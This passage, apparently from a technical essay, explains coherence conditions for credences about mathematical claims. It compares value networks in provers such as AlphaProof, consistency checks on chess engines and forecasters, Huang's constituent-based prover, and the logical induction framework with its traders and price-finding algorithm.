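Convergence alone guarantees little. A program could give a claim arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof, then switch to 1. Inductive coherence is a stronger requirement. Let Mₙ(φ) be the program's estimate at stage n, and suppose that a fast procedure lists triples of sentences φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ, exactly one of which is provably true for each n. ("Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n.) The main condition is that

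Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

This also makes the estimates for equivalent sentences approach each other. If φₙ and ψₙ are always equivalent, exactly one of φₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction is true, and so is exactly one of ψₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction. In each case the sum of the three estimates tends to 1, and subtracting one sum from the other gives Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ) → 0. This holds even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow so quickly that the program cannot find them by stage n.

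The requirement does not specify how large n must be, and computing a single estimate may take exponential time or longer. It also covers only some kinds of pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it gives no reason to expect a probability of 1/10 that a remote digit of π is 7.

A value network is a program, so it cannot be coherent about the truth of all mathematical sentences. Its outputs must therefore violate the laws of probability somewhere if they are credences in truth. If they instead estimate the chance that a search will succeed, a good estimator should produce some of the same violations.

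### A claim and its negation

Suppose a critic assigns 0.4 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation. If these numbers are credences in truth, they are fair prices for two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its statement is true. Exactly one of the statements is true, so someone who buys both tickets for 0.5 is certain to collect 1 and gain 0.5, even without knowing which statement is true.

Now suppose that each ticket pays 1 only if a certain prover finds a proof of its statement within an hour. The buyer has no sure gain, because the prover may prove neither statement, in which case the buyer loses 0.5. The numbers may be exactly right, and they imply a 50% chance that the prover will prove neither.

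If the axioms are consistent, the prover cannot prove both a statement and its negation, so its estimates for the two must add up to at most 1, though not necessarily to exactly 1. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 are wrong under any interpretation. If each estimate is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when its statement is proved, someone could sell both tickets for 1.3 and never pay out more than 1.

If we read a value estimate as the probability that a statement is provable, the estimates for a statement and its negation need only sum to at most 1, since the axioms may settle neither. If a finite calculation would settle the question, as with a digit of π, exactly one of the two is provable and the estimates should sum to exactly 1.

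### Equivalent claims and consequences

In the version of arithmetic used earlier, n + 0 = n is true by definition, while proving 0 + n = n requires induction. Both are theorems, so they are equivalent given the axioms, and coherent credences in their truth would both be 1. But a prover that can use only one tactic and no library of earlier results will prove the first and fail on the second, so the correct estimates of its success are 1 and 0.

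If two tactics lead to states that differ only in the names of variables or the order of identical hypotheses, AlphaProof merges the states and keeps the tactic that takes less computation. This ensures that equivalent statements get the same estimate in the simplest cases, and it avoids exploring the same state twice.

The rule about consequences can fail by an even wider margin. The statement "8051 = 83 × 97" implies "8051 has a factor between 80 and 90", and both are easy to prove. If n is instead a 600-digit product of two large primes, p and q, a prover can still prove "n = p × q", with p and q written out, just by multiplying. But proving "n has a factor between a and b", where p lies somewhere in a very wide range from a to b, may require finding p, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for well-chosen primes of this size. A perfect estimator of search success would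 give the first statement about n nearly 1 and the second nearly 0, although the first implies the second.

This also happens in ordinary mathematics. The statement that the first n odd numbers add up to n² implies that they add up to a perfect square, but the stronger statement is easier to prove by induction. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². The weaker hypothesis, that they add up to some perfect square, isn't enough to show that the total is still a square after adding 2n + 1.

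Once a prover has proved the stronger statement "n = p × q" and kept it as a lemma, it can prove the claim about a factor in a few steps, so its estimate for that claim should rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The rule about consequences then holds approximately for the implications that the prover can easily use, much as Hacking's version requires people to respect only the logical relations they know about.

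| Condition | Truth | Provability | Search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem gets 1 | required | required | not required |
| A claim and its negation | sum is 1 | sum is at most 1 | sum is at most 1 |
| Equivalent claims match | required | required | not required |
| A consequence gets at least as much as its premise | required | required | not required |

The entries marked "required" describe an ideal, so a violation there is an error, but often an excusable one because no program fully meets the ideal. Where the last column says "not required", a violation may be correct, and a critic without it would predict the prover's behaviour less accurately.

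Estimates of search success must still obey the laws of probability for the events they describe. With the same seed, a search that succeeds within 100 expansions also succeeds within 200, so the estimate for 200 must be at least as high. The estimated chance of proving both of two subgoals must also stay within the limits given earlier for joint success. Breaking these rules is always an error. No theorem rules out a perfectly coherent program here, since a program could run every search to the end of its budget and answer 1 or 0. But an estimate that takes as long as the search is useless for guiding it.

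### AlphaProof's disproofs as a test

AlphaProof already has most of what a test of these conditions would need. It has a tactic that negates a goal. The tactic first moves all the hypotheses back into the goal, so that it negates the complete statement, and then simplifies the result. For instance, "every n has property A" becomes "some n lacks property A". In the main phase of training, the system that hands out problems assigns a disproof in half of the attempts, chosen at random.

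The value head could evaluate both a statement and its negation, without any search, for each of the roughly 80 million statements in the training collection. Adding the two Q values would not be a fair test, however, because they reflect proof length rather than the chance of success. A Q of 0.95 for a statement and 0.90 for its negation would mean a proof of about 6 tactics if the statement is provable and about 11 or 12 if the negation is, so a sum of 1.85 is not a contradiction.

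One could instead take the statements that AlphaProof has settled and check how often the side it proved, whether the statement or its negation, had the higher value. Choosing the side with the higher value might favour negations, since the negation of a general claim often needs only a counterexample and may have a short proof. A better test would fit a curve that uses both values to predict the probability that a statement is proved rather than disproved, and then try it on new statements. If the curve predicted well, AlphaProof's values would contain information about truth even though nobody trained them to predict it.

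A test of search success would need new runs, because the existing records do not give comparable success rates for a statement and its negation. The training system gives a problem 250 search simulations at first and 17% more for each recent failure, up to a cap of 16,000, so the records mix different budgets. It also stops working on a statement once AlphaProof has disproved it. Running the prover several times on each statement and its negation, with a fixed budget, would make the rates comparable.

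Other parts of the system could supply further tests. Hubert and colleagues checked automatic translations into Lean by having AlphaProof try to prove them equivalent to experts' versions. Each success yields two differently worded statements known to be equivalent, and one could compare their values. Four of the 2024 Olympiad problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a language model produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. Different complete answers to the same problem can't both be correct, so coherent credences in them would add up to at most 1.

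Hubert and colleagues do not report a comparison of this kind, and nobody else appears to have published one for AlphaProof.

### A network trained to recognise tautologies

The closest evidence about a value network comes from propositional logic, a much simpler logic whose formulas contain only "and", "or", "not", "implies" and letters that stand for whole statements. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its letters, and every tautology has a proof. A truth table shows whether a formula is a tautology, so a program can be fully coherent about which formulas are tautologies, at least when there are few letters. With eight letters, the table has 256 rows.

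Amato, Balestra and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Guiding Proof Search in Propositional Logic*, trained a network to output the probability that a formula is a tautology, then used it as a prover's value function. The training labels came from truth tables rather than search results. Violations of the rules about theorems, equivalents and consequences are therefore errors, and cannot be explained by saying that the estimates concern search success.

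The dataset contained 13,000 formulas, of which 26% were tautologies, and a fifth of the formulas were kept for testing. The network classified 99.3% of the test formulas correctly. It missed 14 of the 680 tautologies and wrongly classified 4 of the 1,920 other formulas as tautologies.

Its errors show clear incoherence. All tautologies are equivalent and should get the value 1, but one that it missed got 0.0096. Another got 0.49, although it had the form "A implies A", where A was a compound formula, and the training method had deliberately included formulas of this form. One formula that is not a tautology got 0.83. Anything implies a tautology, so this formula implies the one that got 0.0096, and the two values violate the rule that a formula can't be more probable than its consequences.

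The loss function explains part of this. To help the network with the rarer class, Amato and colleagues used a modified log loss that puts less weight on examples the network already gets nearly right. With their settings, and with y = 1 for a tautology, the loss for an output q is

−0.25 y (1 − q)³ ln q − 0.7 (1 − y) q^2.5 ln(1 − q).

With ordinary log loss, the best output for a group of formulas that the network cannot distinguish is the fraction that are tautologies. With this loss, the best output is about 0.41 if half are tautologies, about 0.49 if about 75% are, and about 0.57 if 90% are. The network's raw outputs are therefore not probabilities. A recalibration curve would improve many of them, but it could not repair the pair with 0.83 and 0.0096, because they are in the wrong order.

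Incoherent values still helped the search. With five simulations per step and at most five steps, the prover found proofs for 91.4% of the 680 test tautologies when the network guided it, and for 56.8% when every state had a value of 0.5 and every move had the same prior probability. The gain comes from the network's influence on the choice of moves as well as from its values.

### Tests on chess engines and forecasters

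Researchers have tested coherence more directly outside theorem proving. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in systems whose answers are hard to check. Two chess positions that are equivalent under the rules should get the same evaluation, even if nobody knows the correct one. They found cases in which a chess engine gave such positions opposing evaluations.

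If an engine evaluates two equivalent boards differently, at least one evaluation is wrong as an estimate of the result under perfect play, which is the same for both. Both evaluations could in principle still be correct predictions of how the engine's own games would end, if it played one version well and the other badly. Playing many games from both boards would show whether they are. The same ambiguity arises when a prover assigns different values to two equivalent theorems.

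Forecasts of future events do not have this ambiguity, because a forecaster that gives inconsistent ones has made a mistake about the world. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records, and some of its forecasts rose and fell as the target year got later. A record for the fastest time can only stay the same or fall. If it is below some figure in 2030, it will also be below that figure in 2035, so the probability for 2035 must be at least as high as the probability for 2030.

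*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the idea of a sure gain to measure inconsistency and to correct it. The correction, called ArbitrageForecaster, works with a scoring rule such as the logarithmic score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Take the forecasts 0.4 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation, and replace them with r and 1 − r. The total score then improves by

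2 ln r − ln(0.4 × 0.9) if the claim is true, and

2 ln(1 − r) − ln(0.6 × 0.1) if it is false.

The improvement guaranteed in both cases is largest when the two expressions are equal. This happens at r = 0.71, where the improvement is about 0.34. The forecasts of 0.4 and 0.1 thus become 0.71 and 0.29, and the 0.34 measures how inconsistent the original forecasts were.

A single correction may not make the forecasts for a claim and its negation add up to 1. The method corrects the forecast for a claim using the model's forecast for its negation, and corrects the forecast for the negation using the model's forecast for the double negation. The corrected forecasts add up to 1 only if the model gives the double negation the same forecast as the original claim. According to the paper, this should be roughly true, so the method should work especially well for negation. The paper also analyses a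 version that applies the correction repeatedly.

Applying the same correction to a critic would be a mistake if the critic estimates search success. Suppose 0.4 and 0.1 are the true chances that a prover will prove the claim and its negation. The corrected values of 0.71 and 0.29 score 0.34 better if the prover proves either one, but 0.96 worse if it proves neither, which happens half the time. On average, the correction lowers the score by about 0.31. The right rules for testing a critic's consistency therefore depend on what it estimates.

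### Beliefs over possible worlds

An ordinary critic evaluates a claim and its negation separately, and nothing in its design connects the two numbers. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) proposes a prover whose credences obey some of the laws of probability by construction. The prover would store weights for complete descriptions of the world and calculate its credence in a sentence by adding the weights of the descriptions that make the sentence true.

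The descriptions come from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who showed how to list all the possibilities that a first-order sentence can distinguish. Huang's example is a language with one relation, x < y, and no assumptions about how it behaves. An individual either is or isn't less than itself, which gives 2 kinds. Whether a second individual is less than the first, whether the first is less than it, and whether it is less than itself together give 8 kinds of companion. A fuller description of the first individual also includes which kinds of companion exist for it, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of individual at this level of detail. A description of the whole world, called a constituent, lists which of these 512 kinds exist, so there are 2⁵¹² constituents, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

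Each sentence with at most two nested quantifiers ("every" or "some") is equivalent to a list of these constituents, called its distributive normal form. For example, "Every individual has a smaller one" corresponds to the constituents in which every kind of individual that exists has a smaller companion. Sentences with more nested quantifiers require finer constituents, which come from splitting the coarser ones. Huang arranges the constituents in a tree where the root has a weight of 1 and each constituent's weight is the sum of the weights of its refinements.

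This structure guarantees several of the conditions. A sentence and its negation divide the constituents between them, so their credences always add up to 1. The credence in "φ and ψ" is never higher than the credence in φ or in ψ, and the credence in "φ or ψ" is never lower than the credence in either.

The other conditions can fail because many constituents are contradictory without being obviously so. For example, a constituent might include an individual with a companion of a kind that another part of the description rules out. Some contradictions are easy to detect, but no program can detect all of them. Until a prover finds a contradiction, it will leave some weight on an impossible world. Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are different contradictory constituents, each with positive weight. Then δ₁ is equivalent to "δ₁ and δ₂", since both are always false. But the normal forms of δ₁ and δ₂ have no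 constituent in common, so the conjunction has a credence of 0 while δ₁ has a positive one. Theorems can also get a credence below 1, because their normal forms may leave out contradictory constituents that still have weight.

When the prover discovers a contradiction in a constituent, it moves that constituent's weight to the nearest surviving relatives in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose constituent A has a weight of 0.6, split into refinements with 0.4 and 0.2, and constituent B has 0.4. If the second refinement of A is found impossible, the first receives its weight and rises to 0.6, while B stays at 0.4. This is Bayesian only within A, although Huang describes it as a form of Bayesian updating. Ordinary conditioning would divide all the surviving weights by 0.8, giving A and B 0.5 each.

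If the prover gives a constituent zero weight only after finding a contradiction in it, its credences converge to those of a logically omniscient reasoner, regardless of the order of its discoveries. Its credence in any one sentence changes only a finite number of times, but no program can calculate that number in advance. Its credence in a theorem may fall before it reaches 1.

The prover declares a sentence proved when its credence reaches 1, which means that every constituent outside the sentence's normal form has zero weight. This is a valid proof if the prover has removed weight only from constituents it has shown to be contradictory. An output of 1 from a learned critic does not prove the sentence.

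Huang suggests learning good weights through a two-player game called Pathfinder, which would suit AlphaZero-style self-play. On each turn, a player either picks a refinement of the current constituent or challenges it as contradictory. A challenger wins if the constituent is contradictory and loses otherwise. Every consistent constituent has a consistent refinement, so two perfect players would continue forever. Playing well requires recognising contradictions, which is the skill the prover needs. In practice, a referee could check for contradictions only up to some depth.

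Huang's strategy for the game confuses the credence that a constituent describes the actual world with the credence that it is consistent. A player challenges the current constituent with probability 1 − w, where w is the player's credence that it describes the actual world. Many constituents can be consistent, but only one of each depth can describe the actual world. If a hundred are consistent and share the weight equally, each has a weight of 0.01, so even an omniscient player would challenge a consistent constituent 99% of the time and lose. Huang's proposition that an omniscient player following this strategy plays perfectly is therefore false as stated, though letting an omniscient player challenge only constituents with zero weight would fix it.

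The size of the tree is a much harder problem. With three nested quantifiers instead of two, the example with a single relation has 2^(2^(2³⁵ + 1)) constituents. No computer could store a weight for each one, or even write out their number in ordinary digits. Huang therefore presents the proposal as a thought experiment and did not build it.

A second game, Trailblazer, would reduce the size by grouping constituents and giving each group a single weight. On each turn, a player could also split the current group into smaller ones, so the system would add detail only where it was useful. However, grouping makes the system incomplete. If a group contains some worlds in which a sentence is true and others in which it is false, the system cannot express that sentence at that level of detail, and so cannot prove it however long it runs.

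## How logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims

Huang's prover would need a tree too large to store to obey some laws of probability at every moment. Logical induction lets its credences break the laws of probability on any particular day, as long as no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from the mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the rest of the theory from this one requirement, including coherence in the long run.

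### Shares, prices and proofs

The theory treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share on day n. A price of 0.6 is a standing offer to buy or sell shares at 0.6. A day is one round of computation, and later days allow more computation.

A separate program, the deductive process, releases theorems and never withdraws them. By day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, which might contain, for example, every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. In that case, a theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters is not released until day one million, but a good price for it should be high long before then.

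The value of a collection of shares is uncertain until the proofs arrive, so the theory assigns it a value in every plausible world. A plausible world is any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that agrees with Dₙ and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many plausible worlds are in fact impossible. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the process has released theorems that rule it out.

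A trader is a program that bets against the prices. On day n it runs in time polynomial in n and outputs a strategy, a rule giving the number of shares to buy or sell for each possible set of prices. One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ". If φ costs 0.5 and "not not φ" costs 0.6, it buys a tenth of a share of the first for 0.05 and sells a tenth of a share of the second for 0.06. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel and the trader keeps 0.01, whatever φ means and whether or not it is true.

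Strategies must respond continuously to prices, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 0.5". A trader that bought a share of χ at any price below 0.5, and sold one at any other price, would profit whatever the price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can set its price there.

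### The criterion

Let Hₙ be a trader's total holdings after day n, counting both shares and the cash it has received or spent, and let w(Hₙ) be their value in a world w. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ w(Hₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and w is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains eventually exceed any amount.

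A sequence of market prices meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, given the deductive process. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor.

A trader can exploit a market without owning shares in any theorem. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. If the deductive process then releases the theorem "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. The trader has gained at least 5, even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ. If it could repeat the purchase forever, its gains would have no limit.

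Traditionally, a reasoner is coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that a bookmaker can do this after learning a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know. Coherence in this sense therefore requires logical omniscience. A logical inductor may lose money to better-informed traders, but no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it.

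### A trader who buys theorems at 0.6

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the deductive process releases it only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose the market prices each φₙ at 0.6 until day 2ⁿ.

A cautious trader buys one share of φₙ on day n, but only if it has no other bet still open.

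| Day | Purchase at 0.6 | Proof appears | Total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | day 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | φ₂ | day 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | φ₄ | day 16 | 1.2 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | day 65,536 | 1.6 |

This trader can lose at most 0.6, which happens if φ₁ turns out to be false. Its gains grow by 0.4 with every proof, without limit, so it exploits the market, and a logical inductor would not produce these prices.

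The same argument works for any price threshold below 1. For example, a trader that buys φₙ on day n only when its price is below 0.99 gains at least 0.01 per share. If such prices kept recurring, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor they must eventually stop. Since this holds for every threshold below 1, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even though the proof of φₙ does not appear until day 2ⁿ. The proof of φ₁₀₀ appears about 10³⁰ days after day 100, but the price is not guaranteed to be close to 1 by day 100.

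An eager trader that bought a share every day would also win all its bets eventually. But by day 1,000 it would have spent 600, and the process would have released only nine of the theorems it bet on. If nothing else in D₁₀₀₀ bears on the other 991, a world in which they are all false is still plausible, and in that world the trader has lost 591. This possible loss keeps growing, so the eager trader does not exploit the market. The definition does not count winnings from bets that are certain to win but not yet settled.

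The cautious trader must check whether its bets have settled, which can take longer than its time limit allows. In the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader runs the check for as long as it can and treats the bet as open until the check finishes. This delays its purchases but does not end them. To keep the strategy continuous, it also buys fractions of a share when the price is close to its limit.

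### Finding the prices

The program that sets prices has to guard against infinitely many traders, but it can process only finitely many each day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does this in four steps.

The algorithm first lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program outputs a valid strategy within the limit, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficient trader appears in the list, and the first n traders on the list take part on day n.

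The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy with budget b trades normally until a trade would push its losses above b in some plausible world. The algorithm shrinks that trade to fit what is left of the budget, and the copy never trades again. For example, after 23 days, the eager trader's copy with a budget of 10 has spent 13.8 and four of its theorems have appeared, so it could be down by 9.8. Another share would cost 0.6, but only 0.2 of the budget remains, so the copy buys a third of a share on day 24 and then stops. Copies with bigger budgets also stop, but later. The cautious trader never risks more than 0.6, so even its copy with a budget of 1 trades freely.

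Next, the algorithm adds all the copies into one combined trader. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so later traders and bigger budgets count for less. The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the combined trader can lose at most 2.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. With a single sentence at price p, one trader might buy 10(0.7 − p) shares and another 30(0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 22 − 40p shares, which is zero at p = 0.55, where one trader's purchase matches the other's sale. If the combined trader would still buy at a price of 1 or still sell at a price of 0, the algorithm can set the price there, because nobody can profit from buying a share at 1 or selling one at 0.

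With many sentences, the demand for each may depend on the prices of all the others. Each price can be adjusted by adding the number of shares of that sentence the combined trader would buy, then cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0. The algorithm approximates such a list by trying lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. Its total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

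No trader on the list can therefore exploit the market. If the kth trader did, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 in total on the others, so its own gains would be unlimited. This is impossible because its gains are less than 1. A computable logical inductor therefore exists for every deductive process.

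The same calculation bounds how much any one budgeted copy can gain. Its gains times 2^(−k−b) must be less than 3, so it must gain less than 3 × 2^(k+b). For the 100th trader with a budget of 1, that is about 8 × 10³⁰. If the trader buys theorems at 0.6 and gains 0.4 on each, the bound allows nearly 2 × 10³¹ purchases before the prices must change. Other traders may correct the prices much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee this.

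### Convergence and coherence

Several results hold for every logical inductor if the axioms are consistent and the deductive process eventually rules out every world that contradicts them.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle without ever holding more than one share.

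The prices converge to coherent limits. This is consistent with the proof that no program can compute coherent credences, because a program can compute the prices on any given day but cannot compute all of their limits.

If the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 1/2 or less, another at 1/4 or less, a third at 1/8 or less, and so on. Twenty shares would cost less than 1 in total and would be worth 20 in a world where φ is true, and such a world always remains plausible.

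The market over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, but it does become confident about every finite version of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. Gaifman's condition would require the price of the general statement to tend to 1 as well, but no computable process can satisfy that condition while also being coherent in the limit. The limiting price is therefore 1 for provable statements and less than 1 for true statements that the axioms leave open.

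### Patterns that run ahead of proof

The slow program example illustrates a general theorem. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1. If the sentences are all refutable instead, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0. The length of the proofs doesn't matter. The pace of one sentence a day doesn't matter either, because the sentences at positions 2, 4, 6, … or 1, 4, 9, … form a sequence that can also be written down in polynomial time.

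Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. Every logical inductor meets the main condition of inductive coherence, so the probabilities of the slow program's three possible outputs on input n have a sum that approaches 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven probabilities approaches 3. The same theorem covers any linear inequality between truth values, so a consequence eventually gets at least as high a probability as its premise, as long as a program can list the pairs efficiently.

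These results also apply to search success. Let sₙ be the sentence "this prover, with this seed, proves φₙ within 512 expansions". A logical inductor assigns separate probabilities to sₙ and φₙ, and might for a time give sₙ 0.3 and φₙ 0.95. If the prover works from the same axioms as the inductor, "sₙ implies φₙ" is a theorem for every n. Any amount by which the probability of sₙ exceeds that of φₙ on day n must therefore shrink to zero as n grows.

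### Calibration and apparent randomness

The calibration theorem concerns an efficient sequence of sentences that the axioms settle one way or the other. Take those whose price on their own day is between, say, 0.75 and 0.85, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to a number in that range. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often. (To respect continuity, the theorem counts sentences near the edges of the range only partly.)

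The exception for fractions that do not converge is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster is tied to a remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is sensible for every sentence. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next cluster is false, the share of true sentences falls to at most 10% by the end of that cluster. The prices therefore look badly calibrated most of the time, even though there may be no efficient way to improve them.

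A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can fake calibration by also giving 80% to a few claims it is certain of. A stronger theorem rules this out by letting any efficient rule select the sentences, including one that depends on past and present prices, as long as it does so continuously. If the average difference between price and truth value converges on the selected sentences, it converges to 0. It always converges if the selected sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to find out whether each one is true before the next comes up.

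Logical induction, unlike inductive coherence, can give a reason to expect a probability of 1/10 that a remote digit of π is 7. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit is 7, where the digit is too remote to calculate by day n. Suppose that every efficient selection rule of the kind just described that picks infinitely many of these sentences picks true ones a tenth of the time. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. If this price kept returning to 0.05, a trader could buy at those times and gain an average of 0.05 per share. The price of each sentence moves to 0 or 1 later, once the process settles the digit.

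A version of this theorem with a weaker condition covers the clusters. The condition requires unpredictability only against selection rules that limit how much they pick before earlier answers can come in, so one huge cluster can't dominate the average. If the digits that decide the clusters are unpredictable in this sense, the prices tend to 0.5.

### Trust in later prices

If a search's value estimates should not drift predictably, neither should these prices. Stating this condition requires the expected value of an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1, which logical induction calculates from prices. With four evenly spaced thresholds, the expected value is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4". If these prices are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value is 0.6. On day n, the calculation uses n thresholds.

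A future price is such a quantity, because the algorithm that will produce it is a definite program. Let f(n) be a later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For an efficient sequence of sentences, today's price and today's expectation of the later price satisfy

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[price of φₙ on day f(n)] → 0.

Another theorem is, roughly, that the present credence in φ, given that φ's later price will be above 0.95, is at least 0.95. The exact statement compares two expected values without dividing by the probability of the condition, so it puts little constraint on the conditional credence if that probability shrinks to zero.

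The condition "above 0.95" must also take effect gradually, because a sharp cutoff fails for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so trusting the later price would be a mistake. Logical inductors handle such sentences without contradiction. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8, its price on that day tends to 0.8 as n grows, and no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

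### Limits of the guarantees

None of these theorems gives a date, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. If a program could, one could test whether a sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while calculating these days for 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and checking whether φ's price is ever at or below a threshold after its day. If φ is provable, the search would find a proof. Otherwise, φ's price has a limit below 1, so it would eventually fail one of the checks. This would settle the provability of every sentence, which no program can do for axioms strong enough to describe computation.

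A logical inductor's early prices can be anything. Setting every price to 0 for the first billion days would still leave it a logical inductor, because exploitation requires gains that grow without limit. No finite record of prices can therefore prove or disprove that a system is a logical inductor. The theorems about patterns also apply to sequences of sentences. For a single sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the only guarantee is that the price will eventually settle, not that today's price is sensible.

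The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful. For just 20 sentences, with prices in steps of 0.01, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and the algorithm must test each one against up to about a million combinations of truth values. The tolerance halves every day, so the search needs finer and finer steps. Enforcing budgets and handling a growing list of traders add more computation. A toy version with a few sentences and hand-picked traders will run, but it loses the guarantee against all efficient traders.

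A user interested in Goldbach's conjecture also cannot make the algorithm concentrate on related sentences, whereas a prover's search spends its whole budget on the theorem at hand. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the way the prices change from day to day is "not very transparent". The algorithm finds prices by a brute-force search for numbers that leave the combined trader nothing to gain, so it gives no mathematical reason for a change in price.

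## Whether training a value network approximates logical induction

A logical inductor is far too slow to use, but a trained critic can evaluate a goal in a single pass. Both revise their estimates as proofs accumulate, so training a critic might approximate logical induction with much less computation. The comparison works best for critics whose labels record truth or search success. AlphaProof's values estimate proof length instead, but its training process is documented in detail and shows what data a critic with those labels would learn from.

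### Prices, days, proofs and traders

| Logical induction | Training a critic | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a sentence | Output for a goal | Good, if labels record truth or success |
| Day | Training step | Loose |
| Theorems released by the deductive process | Proofs checked by Lean | Partial |
| Trader | Test for predictable error | Good in form, but the tests are much weaker |

A logical inductor can assign each sentence its own probability, and a theorem's probability tends to 1 once the deductive process outputs it. A value network computes every estimate from the same weights, so a training step on one goal also changes its estimates for others. This allows it to generalise, but it keeps no list of proved theorems and may still assign 0.7 to a goal that the prover has already proved.

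Training steps are a poor match for a logical inductor's days because the inductor has more computation available each day, while a network uses the same amount on a given goal throughout training. Even if training went on forever and the weights converged, the final network would still be a program, so unlike a logical inductor's limiting prices, its outputs could not be coherent about all mathematical truths. A new, larger network would be a closer counterpart to a new day.

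Lean's checking makes a prover's theorems as reliable as those of a deductive process. But the theorems about logical inductors assume that the deductive process eventually rules out every world that contradicts the axioms, whatever probabilities the inductor assigns. The critic guides a prover's searches, so a low value can keep the prover from ever proving a theorem.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, has no traders. But Garrabrant and colleagues write every trade in logical induction as a number of shares multiplied by the difference between a sentence's truth value and its price, and statisticians use the same expression to test a network for predictable errors.

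### Tests as traders

Let x be a goal, f(x) the critic's output, and y the label, which is 1 or 0. A test c takes x and f(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. Its score is

average of c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x)),

taken over the distribution of goals. In market terms, c is the number of shares bought, f(x) is the price, y is what each share turns out to be worth, and the score is the average profit. A predictor is multicalibrated for a class of tests, with tolerance γ, if every test in the class has a score between −γ and γ. The idea comes from research on fairness, where the tests pick out groups of people.

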